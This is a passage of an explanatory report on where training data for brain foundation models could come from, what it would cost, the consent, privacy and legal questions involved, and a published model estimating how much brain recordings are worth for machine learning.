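Companies can record faster. Conduit, a San Francisco start-up, says it collected about 10,000 hours from thousands of people in six months (Tom's Hardware, *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*). It wants to turn brain activity into text, and records with a helmet that combines several kinds of sensor. Its collection would be about nine times larger than the roughly 1,100 hours of people speaking, listening or reading in the registry discussed earlier. But it can average only a few hours per person. The Japanese study of reading aloud suggests that this is too little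 to train a separate decoder for each person, so Conduit's approach depends on data from some people improving decoding for others. If all its recordings were 20-electrode EEG, Conduit would need 14 years at its current pace to record enough for a 1-billion-parameter model.

Implant makers could collect the most detailed data. Hanley and colleagues name Neuralink, Paradromics and Synchron as companies that stream data continuously from patients, and Synchron has announced its own brain foundation model. Someone who used an implant for eight hours a day would generate about 2,900 hours of recordings a year, several times the total publicly available for human spikes. Everyday use also supplies approximate labels, because the software records where the cursor was when the user tried to move it. But there are few users, and NDT3's results suggest that their recordings would only slightly reduce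 the calibration a new user needs.

### How the new sources compare with the need

The table shows each source's size in tokens, calculated with the same assumptions as before. The calculations use 20 million hours as a low reading of "tens of millions" and an assumed 256 electrodes for the implants.

| Source | Hours | Tokens | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM's collection, two EEG channels | 585,000 | 4.2 billion | 210 million |
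| One year of US hospital EEG | 6.4 million | 460 billion | 23 billion |
| Consumer EEG, all companies | 20 million | 288 billion | 14 billion |
| Interaxon's training data | 50,000 | 0.7 billion | 36 million |
| Stanford, half MEG and half fMRI | 14,000 | 10 billion | 520 million |
| Conduit, if all 20-electrode EEG | 10,000 | 0.7 billion | 36 million |
| Ten implant users for a year | 29,000 | 27 billion | 1.3 billion |

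Only the hospital and consumer totals are large enough to train a model with more than a few billion parameters. None of the totals is large enough for a 70-billion-parameter model, but about three years of US hospital EEG would be.

Existing recordings need no new sessions, so their cost lies mainly in extracting them, removing names, converting formats and negotiating agreements. New recordings are expensive. At the hourly prices that Banville and colleagues estimated for EEG, MEG and 3-tesla fMRI, the hours a large model needs would cost:

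| Parameters | EEG | MEG | fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $74 million | $7.7 million | $370 million |
| 7 billion | $500 million | $53 million | $2.6 billion |

MEG looks cheap largely because FlatGPT's tokenizer extracts 20 times as many tokens from an hour of MEG as one-second patches do from an hour of EEG. If each of those tokens contains less information, MEG's true price is higher. At these prices for MEG and 7-tesla fMRI, Stanford's 14,000 hours would cost about $11.5 million to record.

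### Consent, privacy and the law

Many hospital and research collections date from before brain foundation models existed, so participants agreed to treatment or a particular study, not to open-ended model training. Even with more funding, researchers can't get new consent from patients who have died or moved away. An ethics board can sometimes approve reuse without asking each patient again, but that approval may not extend to companies or other countries.

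Interaxon could easily have asked its users for consent to train AI on their recordings, but they did not know it was doing so. After *Science* asked about this, the company's chief marketing officer agreed that it should tell users explicitly, and Interaxon revised its privacy policy. Bradbury points out that removing the recordings' influence from a trained model is extremely difficult, so a customer who objects now can do little about it.

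The investigation also reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six said explicitly that they would not sell the data, and more than two-thirds allowed it to pass to a new owner if the company was bought. Eleven had a policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had no policy.

Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training, but this may not make a recording anonymous, because the signal can identify a person. Hanley and colleagues describe a hypothetical headband company that trains a model on its customers' recordings and a public epilepsy archive. If one customer had also been a patient in the archive, the company might be able to match the recordings and learn that the customer had epilepsy. Researchers have inferred who was in the training data of brain-imaging models and EEG classifiers, though not yet of brain foundation models. It is also unknown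 whether someone could make a brain foundation model reproduce part of a recording it was trained on.

The risk that people could be identified from their recordings is hard to remove without making the data less useful. The features that identify a person overlap with the ones a model needs for diagnosis or calibration. Links to medical records make a collection more useful, but they also reveal more about the people in it.

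Legal protection depends on who made the recording. In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA covers a hospital's EEG but generally not a wellness company's. HIPAA lets hospitals share records after deleting listed identifiers such as names and dates, but this method was designed for records that don't themselves identify the patient. Colorado and California extended their consumer privacy laws to neural data in 2024, but most states have not. In Europe, *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, September 2026), nonbinding advice from an ethics group to the European Commission, argues that data protection alone is too narrow. It recommends that regulators consider the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices, because such systems may infer people's mental states and influence them.

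These rules also tend to let companies use public data without sharing their own. Emotiv, another headband maker, trained a model on the public Temple University corpus together with its own users' recordings. Academic researchers can't use a company's recordings unless the company decides to share them. Some firms now license brain data, which could widen access for developers who can pay and give companies a reason to collect recordings they don't need for their own devices.

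### Shared standards or larger models?

Even with permission to use recordings, a developer must combine data that differ in sensors, file formats and descriptions of what people were doing. Some researchers think the field should solve this compatibility problem first. Their best precedent is AlphaFold, which was trained on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had deposited protein structures in a common format for decades. They think this shared archive made AlphaFold possible and that neuroscience has no equivalent.

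Eva Dyer and Blake Richards, who both helped develop POYO, put more trust in scale. In The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* (2025), they apply the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computation tend to beat clever, specialised ones. They argue that experiments can never control every influence on the brain, so results from one narrow set-up are unlikely to generalise. Large models trained on varied, messy data could instead learn to deal with that complexity.

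There is some evidence that models can work across different equipment and electrode layouts. BrainWave, fine-tuned to detect seizures on recordings from a Czech hospital, worked at the Mayo Clinic in the US without further training, even though the equipment and patients were different. REVE worked with many electrode layouts. But Csaky's early MEG models collapsed on a single study's data, and MAPA and BaRISTA needed good information about electrode locations.

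A model can therefore learn to handle different layouts if someone has recorded them, but it can't recover a missing electrode position or work out what a patient was watching. A minimum standard for describing recordings would probably help more than making every laboratory use the same equipment. Dyer and Richards also want pooled, standardised archives maintained by paid engineers, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much to standardise before training.

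### What would the recordings be worth?

The value of more recordings depends on how they are used. One proposal is to improve ordinary AI systems by training them partly on brain activity. In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) calculate when this would be worthwhile. They compare brain samples, such as a picture and one person's response to it, with task samples, such as a picture and its correct label.

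In the model, each input is a list of d numbers. The recorded brain activity depends on only k combinations of those numbers, plus noise, and the correct label is a weighted sum of all d numbers, plus noise. Training first uses the brain samples to find the k combinations, then uses labels to fit the task, with a penalty for relying on anything outside those combinations. The trained system needs no brain recordings.

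The exchange rate is the number of extra labels that would improve the system as much as one brain sample. When there are already many labels, it is approximately

exchange rate = (1 − k/d) × σ² / [n × m²/(d − k) + δ]

Here n is the number of brain samples and σ² is the noise in the labels. The misalignment m measures how much of the task depends on features the recordings miss. The constant δ measures how hard it is to learn from the brain, given the noise and the alignment.

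Each additional brain sample is worth less than the last because n is in the denominator. The total value approaches a ceiling of σ² × (d − k)² / (d × m²) labels. The table uses the input size from the paper's fMRI example, with d = 4,096, k = 410 and one sample every two seconds. The values σ² = 1 and δ = 0.5 are illustrative.

| fMRI recorded | Labels saved, m = 0.05 | Labels saved, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
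| 1 hour | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| 100 hours | 260,000 | 12,700 |
| 1,000 hours | 940,000 | 13,200 |
| 10,000 hours | 1.27 million | 13,300 |

With poor alignment, nearly all the benefit comes from the first 100 hours. Even with good alignment, going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours adds only about a third. The saving is also a smaller share of the total when labels are plentiful. An extra 1.27 million labels matter a great deal to a developer with one million, but hardly at all to one with a billion.

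Brain data helps because a system can learn, with fewer labels, to disregard details of a picture that people's brains don't respond to. Lewis and colleagues find that, with very large samples, brain data adds nothing for the features the brain does respond to. Training on brain data can therefore make a system more robust when irrelevant details change, but the system can do worse than one trained on labels alone when inputs are designed to exploit what the brain ignores.

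To decide whether to pay for recordings, they compare costs:

F = (cost of a label / cost of a brain sample) × (1 − k/d) × σ²/δ

With a large budget, collecting brain data is worthwhile only if F is greater than 1. At $935 per hour of 3-tesla scanning, an fMRI sample costs about 52 cents. Paying a person $15 an hour to label a picture every two seconds costs less than one cent per label, so an fMRI sample is about 62 times as expensive. In the paper's fMRI example, a cost ratio of 20 was already too high to justify any recording. With the values in the table above, recording would be worthwhile only if a label cost more than 29 cents. Brain data is therefore most promising for tasks where labels are scarce or require an expert, as long as the brain activity reflects what matters for the task.

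Real brains and AI systems are far from linear, and these calculations overstate the value of brain data. Lewis and colleagues chose favourable settings for their main examples and assumed that the developer knows k. They checked the formulas in simulations with only eight inputs instead of 4,096, and have not yet tested them on real recordings. The model also predicts that recordings unrelated to the task can help slightly by limiting how much the system fits noise. Researchers who find a small gain from brain data should therefore repeat the training with scrambled recordings.

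The exchange rate requires a known input for every brain response, so it can't be used to value recordings of sleep or rest. It also doesn't apply to diagnosis or brain–computer interfaces, where the system must read brain activity every time someone uses it. For example, training on more labelled photographs wouldn't teach a system to recognise a seizure.
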